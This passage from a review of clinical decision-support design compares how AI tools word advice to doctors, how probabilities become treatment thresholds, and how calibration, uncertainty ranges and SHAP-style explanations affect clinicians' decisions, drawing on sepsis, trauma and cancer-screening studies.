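Recommendations were popular in the surveys of trauma physicians and primary care clinicians, but neither survey asked how firmly a tool should word them. Software can tell a doctor what to do, offer several choices, rule some out, or only warn of a danger. The table gives an invented example of each kind of advice for the injured girl described earlier.

| Form of advice | What the screen shows | What the doctor still has to decide |
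|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Start a blood transfusion | Whether to agree |
| Options to consider | Transfuse now, or give fluid and recheck in ten minutes | Which option to take, if either |
| Options to avoid | Do not observe without treatment | What to do instead |
| Descriptive flag | High risk of serious bleeding | Whether the risk calls for action, and which action |
| Information synthesis | Blood pressure falling, heart rate high, ultrasound positive | What the findings mean and what to do about them |

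Recommendations leave doctors the least to work out, but they also settle questions that are not purely medical. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article, argues that any system that recommends an action presupposes value judgments, such as where to set the threshold for transfusion. Descriptive support leaves those judgments to the doctor, though the article points out that this kind of support isn't neutral either. A surgical resident who tried the trauma display built by Mastrianni and colleagues had the same doubt about information synthesis, saying it could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information".

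### The case for a clear answer

In 2005, Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed trials of decision support to find out which features successful systems shared. They linked success to giving a recommendation rather than only an assessment of the patient. *Quality of prenatal and maternal care*, which describes software for clinics in rural sub-Saharan Africa, compares the software with the review's list of success factors and reports that it lacked only a few.

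That history gives only limited support for recommendations. The review compared systems that differed in many ways, so other features of the systems that gave recommendations may have contributed to their success. Most early systems also applied written rules, so their recommendations were usually based on a guideline. The average benefit of decision support is also small. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a 2020 analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8%. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* also reports that results vary widely, with some trials finding large improvements and others almost none.

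Clinicians who like recommendations give more practical reasons, including clarity and speed. The trauma physician, for example, did not know what to do with "medium risk". Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, interviewed German intensive care doctors who said they would gladly use a tool that reached a sensible prescription faster than they could.

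Some clinicians also value a recommendation that contradicts them. One emergency physician in the trauma experiment wrote that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong because "it forces me to stop and think". Participants in that experiment made correct decisions more often with AI synthesis and recommendations than with no AI support.

### The case against being told what to do

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol, England. One doctor said, "I'm really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system," and preferred to see the data and then decide. An alert might prompt this doctor to take a second look at the patient, but the doctor would not act on the alert alone.

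The group thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". Another doctor would distrust a system that repeatedly flagged patients as able to leave intensive care, but would be more likely to trust one that listed the factors in favor of discharge. But the doctor who disliked recommendations also worried that a list of three options would make it harder to think of a fourth.

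A third doctor was much more relaxed and expected the team to "respectfully ignore" bad advice, as it already did with other information that didn't fit the patient. The interviews included no consultants, the most senior hospital doctors in Britain, who might find it even easier to ignore an AI system's advice.

Junior doctors may find it harder to disagree with the system. A surgical resident in the trauma experiment expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming its developers had trained it to the best standard. Besides the legal risk that the interviewed trauma doctors had raised, other participants feared that teammates would distrust them for overruling the system. Mastrianni and colleagues argue that if doctors face negative consequences for disagreeing with a recommendation, the recommendation takes away some of their authority while leaving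 them with all the responsibility. Those consequences can be as mundane as the extra paperwork of justifying a different prescription, which doctors in the KINBIOTICS interviews objected to.

Sivaraman and colleagues point out that highly trained clinicians often learn nothing new from AI advice. Such tools tend to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need them least. In difficult cases, experts would welcome help but have to work out whether the advice is any good.

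### An instruction or a flag

The most obvious remedy for over-reliance is softer wording. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada. Each clinician read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies, and chose in each case whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race (white or African-American) and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

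One group of clinicians decided without AI. The others saw the output of a language model that the researchers had either trained to be even-handed or deliberately biased towards suggesting police help for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers presented this output to some clinicians as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). The rest saw only whether the model had flagged a risk of violence.

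Without AI, the clinicians' decisions showed no bias, although the researchers caution that stating race and religion openly may not have triggered hidden prejudices. With instructions from the biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for other men. With flags from the same model, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither clearly different from 1.

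The effect is easier to see in how closely clinicians followed the model. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would do so, whether the model was biased (odds ratio 2.82) or not (2.74). A flag from the biased model had no clear effect (0.87). Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between 2.82 and 0.87 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that flags reduced the racial disparity is weaker, because the intervals for 1.54 and 1.12 overlap heavily.

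However, flags also seem to make good advice less influential. Flags from the unbiased model raised the odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for its instructions. The softer wording may have protected clinicians from bad advice partly by weakening all advice. Calling the police is also not a treatment decision, and medical training doesn't prepare clinicians to recognize when the model is wrong about it. A doctor who treats sepsis every week might be better at resisting a bad instruction about treatment.

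### Three ways to advise on sepsis

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested experienced doctors on the kind of case where they might want help. Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid, which may accumulate in the lungs, or with vasopressors, drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Patients may later need diuretics to remove the fluid. Guidelines cover ordinary cases but help less with a patient who also has heart failure or failing kidneys.

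The AI system built on the group's comparison of each patient with 100 similar past patients. It grouped those 100 by treatment and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. The researchers first checked this advice against the records of 6,928 other patients, giving more weight to periods of care in which the doctors had done what the system would have advised. By this measure, the system did better than the doctors overall, but not for patients with many abnormal results or those whose plausible treatments were very different from each other.

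One possible reason is that doctors treat patients less aggressively if they look well from the end of the bed. More of those patients survive, and the system may then attribute their survival to the lighter treatment. Better software would not necessarily solve this if the records don't include what the doctors saw.

The researchers wrote six difficult cases based on real patients, and 228 US critical care physicians completed the study, each deciding on four to six cases. For each case, they chose one of 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours, which combined a decision about fluid with a decision about vasopressors. Five critical care specialists had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's advice. A decision counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

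The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without AI. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that optimal decisions were more likely with that format than without AI.

| Format | Optimal decisions | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against no AI (95% interval) | p-value |
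|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 0.077 |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) | 0.74 |
| No AI | 47.1% | – | – | – |

No format differed significantly from no AI. The interval for the single recommendation lies entirely above 1, which would normally count as significant, but the p-value was 0.077 after correction for the higher chance of a fluke when making several comparisons. One additional analysis, which counted "good enough" plans and adjusted for the quality of the advice, did show a significant benefit over no AI. The improvement of nine percentage points is therefore promising but not established.

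The single recommendation clearly did better than the options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, found the same difference, but it only narrowly reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving more of the decision to them, but found no sign of this.

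### How doctors improved on weak advice

Doctors who saw the AI's recommendations scored 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI. They did no worse, and possibly better, even though most of the recommendations they saw were poor, and this needs explaining. Their lead over the AI's own score of 31.8% does not show that they overcame poor advice, because doctors could have beaten that score by ignoring the AI.

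In 8.0% of decisions made without AI, doctors chose the plan that the system would have recommended. When they could see the recommendation, they chose it in 26.8% of decisions, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. This is a form of over-reliance, since doctors could not reliably tell which recommendations to follow.

However, many doctors moved towards the advice without accepting all of it, which Sivaraman and colleagues call *advice adaptation*. The researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid decisions along one side and vasopressor decisions along the other. A plan is adjacent to the recommended one if one decision is the same and the other differs by a single step. For example, if the system recommended more than a liter of fluid and no vasopressor, giving the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

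The share of doctors choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was highly significant. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also optimal far more often than plans farther away.

One of the patients was Margaret, a previously healthy 63-year-old with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure was 71/53 after a liter of fluid, and faint crackles in her lungs suggested that more fluid could be risky. Doctors who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than doctors without AI to make the vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The system could not have suggested this plan, because its options included no conditional treatments.

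Adjacent plans can be better only if the best plan lies near the recommendation, as it evidently did in several of these cases. If the system had been badly wrong, moving halfway towards its advice would have made decisions worse. After collecting the data, the researchers also added this analysis to explain the main result, so another experiment should test it directly.

Earlier work by the same group makes the explanation more believable. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four sepsis patients, three of them with AI recommendations. Seven clinicians never let the AI affect a decision, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three either followed it completely or decided for themselves, depending on how unsure they were. The other twelve negotiated, for instance by taking the fluid advice but not the vasopressor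 advice, or by changing the dose. One of the 24 would start with fluid and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond, much like the conditional plan for Margaret.

A recommendation may also make doctors reconsider a case. In the 2026 experiment, seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven comments are not much evidence, but in answers collected after each case, doctors who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own.

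### When a list helps

Lists of options to consider influenced doctors more than the format suggests. When the listed plans were poor, doctors who saw the list chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% for doctors without AI. This gives some support to the Bristol doctor's fear of being confined to three options. The lists could also contain conflicting options, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

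Warnings had a different weakness because doctors without AI rarely chose the plans on the list to avoid, so a correct warning mostly repeated what they already knew. An incorrect warning, however, reduced the share choosing the plans it named from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 participants, all of whom had seen the options to avoid, wrote that being told what not to do was less helpful than being told what to do. Even so, the three groups gave their formats similar usability ratings, so a hospital that relied on satisfaction scores might not notice the difference.

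Lists can work well in other circumstances. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a study that did not involve AI, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. 30.5% of physicians switched away from the opioid when the alert listed one drug, compared with 56.4% when it listed two or more. Across both cases, the figures were 44% and 62%.

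This contradicts an older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which a second alternative made physicians more likely to stay with their existing plan. It is compatible with the sepsis result because the lists were so different. Altinger and colleagues offered only suitable drugs of the same type, with similar risks and benefits. A physician who saw three anti-inflammatories was in effect getting one recommendation, to avoid the opioid, and could choose any of the three. The sepsis lists left the main question open and often included poor answers.

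### Plausible advice and correct advice

Doctors have to judge a recommendation before they know how the patient will fare, so they compare it with what they already believe. In the KINBIOTICS study, Düvel and colleagues showed 19 intensive care physicians from three German clinics the same five sepsis cases. For each case, the pilot tool recommended an antibiotic on admission and again when laboratory findings arrived, usually two or three days later. The researchers warned the physicians that the recommendations were probably not yet reliable.

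Physicians' agreement with the AI ranged from 15 of 18 for one recommendation to 1 of 19 for another. They judged each prescription by whether it made medical sense, not by a general view of AI advice, and their verdicts were often nearly unanimous. More experienced physicians were more confident in accepting or rejecting the advice. When the tool lacked a relevant test result, the physicians found its advice difficult to assess.

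But plausibility is an imperfect test. The tool often recommended piperacillin/tazobactam, which acts against a wide range of bacteria, mainly because it was by far the most common treatment in the training data. It's rarely an absurd choice for a very sick patient with an unknown infection, and younger physicians especially tended to agree with it. But overusing such drugs encourages resistant bacteria, which the project set out to reduce. One physician called piperacillin/tazobactam "an absolute no-go" for a patient with a particular bloodstream infection. An inexperienced doctor could find the standard drug reassuring and not notice that it was wrong for that patient.

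The opposite error is to reject good advice because it is unfamiliar. Eight of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* expected the AI to repeat the guidelines, which generally call for fluid before vasopressors. When it suggested vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, one doctor said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Nobody knows whether that suggestion was right, but some research supports giving vasopressors earlier. If doctors accept only what the guidelines recommend, they can use the tool as a reminder but won't learn anything new from it.

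### Which worries hold up

The fear of over-reliance is justified. Clinicians followed biased instructions about calling the police, and sepsis specialists moved towards poor recommendations about as readily as good ones. Removing the recommendation doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance, because the specialists also followed poor lists and mistaken warnings. The risk may be greater for junior doctors. About 92% of the physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment had at least five years' experience in intensive care, so we can't tell from it how the anxious surgical resident would have done.

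The evidence gives less support to the idea that a recommendation stops experienced doctors from using their own judgment. The specialists who saw one chose a different plan in about 73% of decisions. Freedom to disagree is also not always what clinicians care about most. In *Qualitative Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Stacy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 33 clinicians, mostly residents, about an app that recommends treatment for an irregular heartbeat. On a five-point scale of importance, safety averaged 4.7 and being able to challenge the app averaged 3.85, the lowest of five items. That is still close to "important", and some respondents may have taken their right to disagree for granted.

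These experiments can't settle the worries about teammates and lawyers, because the participants worked alone on written cases and nobody could sue them. In a hospital, disagreeing with the AI might lead to an argument with a colleague or an entry in the patient's record.

Hospitals may even have a reason to make it harder for clinicians to disagree with a system. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a review of 162 trials, which found that the more successful systems tended to require clinicians to give a reason for overriding their advice. That may be sensible for an alert based on a sound guideline. But the sepsis system's recommendation was optimal in only about a third of the difficult cases, so requiring a reason there could discourage the small departures from its advice that seem to have helped the doctors.

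## The probability of an intervention

A learned model usually produces a probability, which software turns into a recommendation by comparing it with a cutoff. Most of the surveyed trauma physicians wanted to see the probability too, though some of those interviewed found a risk level hard to act on by itself. One reason is that "64%" means little to a doctor who doesn't know which event it refers to.

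### Receiving, needing and benefiting

A tool could answer at least three questions about the injured girl, and each requires different data. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | What developers need to know about past patients | Answer for the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Will she receive blood? | Who received it | 64% |
| Does she need blood? | Who needed it, in the judgment of experts | 45% |
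| How much would blood help her? | How similar children fared with and without it, ideally in a randomized trial | Risk of death falls from 9% to 4% |

Hospitals record every transfusion, so the first question is the easiest to answer, but researchers sometimes conflate it with the second. *Indicators of early transfusion in paediatric trauma* analyzes which of 11,849 injured children received blood early, then describes the results as predicting "the need for transfusion". *Identifying Trigger Cues for Hospital Blood Transfusions Based on Ensemble Learning Methods*, a study of injured adults, does much the same. It also excludes the 0.4% of patients who died in the emergency department, some of whom may have needed blood but bled to death before anyone could start a transfusion.

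Mastrianni and colleagues faced this problem when they needed correct answers for their experiment. They had two physicians, one from surgery and one from emergency medicine, independently review the charts of 28 past cases and judge whether each child had needed blood, instead of using the hospital's transfusion records as the answer key. All 28 cases had a borderline predicted risk of transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers dropped the four cases on which the physicians disagreed and used 12 of the other 24 in the experiment.

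Expert judgment is a better standard than the transfusion records, but it would be hard to build a model with it. Two physicians can review 28 charts, but not the thousands that a model may need. A hospital also can't exclude bleeding children whose cases experts would disagree about. Even in this experiment, the displayed risk predictions came from models of who had received treatment. For brain surgery, the researchers counted the operation as proof that the child had needed it.

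A treatment's benefit is even harder to predict, because it is the difference between how a patient would do with the treatment and without it, and nobody can observe both in the same person. Most clinical prediction models aren't designed to compare outcomes under different treatments, according to *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*.

The patients at highest risk are not always the ones a treatment helps most. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* compares two rules for prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, to people in China. One rule selects people with at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease, and the other selects people whose risk a statin would cut by at least 3.8%. Among 40- to 60-year-olds, those selected only by the risk rule had an average systolic blood pressure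 of 165 and an average LDL ("bad") cholesterol of 2.4 mmol/L. Those selected only by the benefit rule averaged 145 and 4.0 mmol/L. A statin helps less when a person's risk comes mostly from blood pressure.

### From a probability to a recommendation

Pauker and Kassirer set out the standard way of turning a probability into a decision in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the rule by comparing the expected results of treating and not treating. Let p be the probability that the patient needs the treatment, B the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

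pB > (1 − p)H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose 100 children each have a 30% chance of needing blood. If doctors transfuse all of them, about 30 will benefit and 70 will be exposed to the risks without benefiting. If the benefit is four times the harm, the total benefit is 30 × 4 = 120 units against 70 units of harm, so the doctors should transfuse. With that ratio, they should transfuse whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If benefit and harm are equal, the comparison is 30 against 70 and the threshold rises to 50%, so they should not transfuse. The model's estimate is 30% in both cases, so a recommendation also depends on a value judgment about how the benefit compares with the harm.

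Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through the real example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. They measure harm by the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill, which they put at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5% for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumor. Finding and treating a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the risk threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

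At that threshold, the model caught 98% of cancers but flagged 39% of the women with benign tumors. At a 50% threshold, it caught 76% of cancers and flagged 10% of the women with benign tumors. Using a 50% threshold implies that failing to treat a cancer is no worse than operating unnecessarily.

Reasonable people can set different thresholds. Wynants and colleagues point out that a false alarm does more harm in a health system with long waiting lists, because it delays care for someone else. Professional bodies disagree too. In 2013, two American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it in a later guideline.

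The rule also works only with the right kind of probability. The girl's 64% chance of *receiving* blood shouldn't be compared with H/(H + B), because it already reflects the thresholds earlier doctors used. When the model predicts a future event, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one, the threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Djulbegovic and colleagues give this threshold as the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots (invented figures), treatment makes sense above a clot risk of 2.5%. For a patient who considers a serious bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold doubles to 5%.

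Few clinicians work this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that the original model never came into wide use, because its thresholds seemed implausibly different from those doctors used in practice.

### Whether 30% means 30%

This arithmetic works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a calibrated model estimates a 30% risk of cancer for each of 100 women, about 30 of them should have it.

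Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In the invented test of the transfusion tool, 100 of 1,000 children received blood. A program that displayed "10%" for every child would be perfectly calibrated for that group but couldn't help anyone decide which child to treat.

Claims of good calibration can also mean different things. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes four levels of calibration. At the lowest, only the average prediction has to match the average outcome, so a model could overestimate the risk for half its patients and underestimate it for the rest. The third requires predictions to be right across the whole range of risk, so that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. According to the review, this is enough to guarantee that decisions based on the model do no harm overall. The fourth requires the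 same for every combination of patient characteristics.

Errors in predicted risk matter most near the treatment threshold. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk was probably between 25% and 45%. If doctors offered extra treatment only above 25%, they would wrongly exclude these patients. If the threshold were 5%, the same error would not change the decision.

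Even accurate predictions can do harm when treatment affects the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital gives less intensive care to patients with a high predicted risk of death. More of them die, and their deaths appear to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that a model is not useful for choosing treatments if it is well calibrated both on past records and after doctors begin using it to make those choices. If the predictions had led to better treatment, fewer patients would have died than the model predicted. The guarantee in the joint replacement review therefore can't extend to every prediction that doctors might act on.

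### Low, medium and high

Many tools replace the percentage with a risk band. Mastrianni and colleagues used an algorithm to sort their models' outputs into low, medium and high risk. Bands are quick to read, but they hide differences between patients. If "medium" runs from 20% to 60%, a child at 59% gets the same label as one at 21% but a different label from one at 61%.

The labels also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. With the 6% threshold for ovarian tumors, a woman with a 7% chance of cancer is labeled high risk. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool for predicting deaths in neurological intensive care. In outside data, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk left the hospital alive. A doctor who saw only "high risk of death" might well assume that most of these patients would die. The paper warns that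 such predictions could make staff pessimistic too early and says that the cutoff should not trigger any limit on treatment.

Wynants and colleagues generally prefer percentages to risk bands, especially when patients want to set their own thresholds. They make an exception for emergencies, where bands can help if each comes with a recommended action. The trauma physician who didn't know what to do about "medium risk" was asking for such a recommendation.

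### A range around the estimate

A tool can also show how uncertain its estimate is. Riley and colleagues explain bootstrapping, a common method in which developers rebuild the model many times on resampled versions of the original data and measure how much a patient's estimate varies. They built two models to predict the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one using data from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. The smaller model gave one patient a 24% risk, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Without the interval, the 24% would have looked as reliable as an estimate from the larger model.

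A wide range of risk estimates may not matter if every value in it supports the same decision. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of prescribing statins above a 10% risk. A range from 30% to 95% is very wide, but every value in it supports treatment. A range from 5% to 30% is narrower but more troublesome because it includes the threshold.

Leaving the range off the screen is reasonable, because the doctor still has to make a decision and the best single estimate is usually enough for that. Accounting for uncertainty in the model can reverse a decision, but this is likely only when the estimate is very close to the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%, and whose estimate falls from 5.1% to 4.7% after this adjustment. The range is more useful for deciding whether to get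 more information first. An oncologist can order another test and wait a week, but the trauma team may have only a few minutes.

Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate these ranges for every model, but they don't recommend always showing them to patients, some of whom may find them confusing or upsetting. A narrow range can also be falsely reassuring. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) argues that the usual methods measure only the uncertainty from sample size. An individual's estimate can also change greatly with the developers' choice of model and the population they studied, and collecting more data solves neither problem.

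### How doctors read these numbers

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as simply right or wrong. A small experiment in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* had more encouraging results. Nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still caught the AI's mistakes, which trust ratings and review times don't measure. Checking an outline against a scan is also easier than checking a risk score, because the physician can see the anatomy.

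In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases. Some displays gave the patient's risk of death, and others gave the risk of receiving vasopressors. Very high or low scores could make physicians more confident in a plan they already had, while moderate scores tended to prompt them to gather more information. One physician read that a patient was "as likely as not to require vasopressors", agreed, and decided to give a small amount of fluid and watch the response. A moderate probability may therefore still be useful, at least when the physician can try something small and wait.

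That display also confused receiving with needing. The score was the share of similar patients who later received vasopressors, but the wording was "require".

The physicians disagreed about which outcome the tool should predict. One thought it should predict death, since nothing else matters if the patient doesn't survive. Another said they thought more about "how are we going to get them off pressors?" Others suggested the risk of needing a breathing tube. The study was too small to show whether any of these scores improved decisions.

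### What primary care clinicians chose

In the cancer-screening survey by Ahluwalia and colleagues, primary care clinicians chose one option for each cancer, and more chose a recommended screening interval than a probability. The type of recommendation also mattered a great deal.

| Output format | Colorectal | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended time until the next screening, with a 95% interval | 52% | 39% | 37% |
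| Five-year probability of cancer, with a 95% interval | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| Screen now, or wait until the date in the national guideline | 14% | 15% | 19% |
| Suspicious areas outlined on the image | Not offered | 10% | 13% |
| None of these tools | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| No answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The yes-or-no recommendation was about as unpopular as the probability, which suggests that clinicians didn't simply want to be told what to do. A recommended interval may be more attractive because it tells them what to do and still reflects differences in risk. A patient due back in one year is presumably at higher risk than one due back in eight. The interval contains a value judgment too, since somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable between tests.

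Only 99 of the 733 clinicians who received the survey gave usable responses, and most worked at one academic hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the recommended interval led by a wide margin for all three cancers.

Another question in the survey suggests that clinicians may value a probability more when it accompanies a recommendation. The question was about how a tool that says only whether a patient needs follow-up after a mammogram should explain its advice. The most popular answer, at 33%, was a five-year probability of breast cancer together with the risk factors that most influenced it. That is about twice the share who had chosen a probability as a tool's main output for breast cancer. However, the clinicians who chose this answer may have mainly wanted the risk factors.

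## Patient inputs, explanations and similar patients

Of the surveyed trauma physicians, 79% wanted to see patient inputs, and a third of the primary care clinicians wanted a cancer probability to be shown with its main risk factors. Developers could meet such requests in at least four ways, shown in the table for an invented patient, a seven-year-old boy who has fallen from a tree. A model estimates a 40% chance that he will receive blood.

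| What the clinician may want | What the screen shows | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| The list of inputs | Age 7; systolic pressure 78; heart rate 150; hemoglobin missing | Whether the data are correct and complete |
| The inputs, with abnormal values highlighted | The same list, with 78 and 150 in red beside the normal ranges for his age | Which findings deserve attention |
| Each input's contribution to the output | Low blood pressure raised the estimate most, and the fast heart rate about half as much | Whether the model weighed the findings sensibly |
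| Past patients like this one | Of the 100 most similar children, 38 received blood | Whether those children really resemble him |

Clinicians can easily confuse the highlighted values with the contributions. The two red numbers are abnormal for a seven-year-old boy, and they would still be red if they had no effect on the model's output.

### What a plain list can catch

A list of inputs is the simplest of the four to build and read. If the physician has just measured a systolic pressure of 98 and the screen shows 78, somebody probably mistyped it. The physician can then discount the estimate without knowing how the model works. The physician can do the same if the heart rate belongs to the child in the next bed or, as with the injured girl, a hemoglobin result hasn't reached the model.

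The list also shows what information the model doesn't use. If pale, clammy skin isn't on it, a physician who can see the boy may have important information that the model lacks.

But an estimate can be unreasonable even when every input is correct. For example, the model might give far too much weight to a slightly fast heart rate. The physician can notice this only if they know how much each input affected the estimate.

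### What a contribution means

Many models add up evidence on a scale called log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 10% chance has odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and log-odds of about −2.2. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero.

Suppose a simple model starts from a baseline of −2.2, then adds 1.2 for the boy's low blood pressure and 0.6 for his fast heart rate:

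−2.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.4

Converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. The contributions also show how much an error in one input changes the estimate. If his true pressure is a normal 98, the model should not have added the 1.2. That leaves log-odds of −1.6, or a 17% chance. In a more complicated model, one input's effect can depend on the others, so the software would have to recalculate the estimate with the corrected value.

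Clinicians may find percentages easier to understand than log-odds, but contributions in percentage points depend on the order in which we add them. If we start from 10% and add the low blood pressure first, the boy's estimate rises to 27%, and the heart rate then adds 13 points. If we add the heart rate first, it contributes only 7 points. A popular method called SHAP averages over the possible orders, which here gives about 10 points for the heart rate and 20 for the blood pressure. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, used SHAP because clinicians wanted to compare the most influential inputs with their own judgment.

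An input's contribution describes how the model used it, and the input need not be a cause of the patient's condition. If the boy's heart is racing because he is frightened, slowing it with a drug would lower the model's estimate without making him less likely to need blood. An input can also reflect what staff already suspect. If ambulance crews warn the blood bank whenever they think a child is bleeding, "blood bank warned" could make a large contribution even though the warning didn't cause the bleeding.

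The ranking of inputs may also change if developers train the model on different patients. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns that its SHAP rankings of inputs are specific to the model and could vary by chance in a small group of patients from one hospital.

Clinicians generally like SHAP charts, which use colored bars to show how much each input contributed to a prediction, but they don't always know what the bars measure. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," said one of the heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Most participants found the chart intuitive after a short explanation, and some wanted it to include normal ranges. Another participant was pleased that the most important input was the one they would have guessed. That is a reasonable check, but a model can rely on the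 inputs a clinician expects and still be wrong about the patient.

### A survey of four explanation methods

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 US clinicians to compare four ways of explaining a prediction. A language model had used admission notes to predict whether patients would die in the hospital. Each clinician saw one example of each kind of explanation, then rated and ranked them. About 78% of the clinicians were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were physicians.

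| Explanation | How the software produced it | What clinicians liked | What they complained about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | GPT-4 wrote the top reasons for and against the prediction | 16 found them intuitive, and 15 found them accurate | Some reasons were weak, and there were no confidence levels |
| Highlighted words (LIME) | The software altered the note and measured how the prediction changed | For 14, the words matched their own thinking | Some words were irrelevant or repeated |
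| Highlighted words (attention) | The software marked the words with the largest weights inside the model | Nine liked the simple, single color | 21 said that words were irrelevant, including "of" and "with" |
| Similar patients | The software found three past patients with similar notes | Seven saw clinical uses, such as planning treatment | 14 criticized the quality, and some wanted closer matches |

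Fifteen clinicians liked written reasons best and 12 preferred the LIME highlights, but none ranked the attention highlights first. Clinicians were least keen to use similar patients in practice, but more of them said that seeing similar patients increased their trust than said so of either kind of highlighting. Urgency mattered here too. One participant said, "Highlight saves time and we need that," but thought written reasons would be better with more time.

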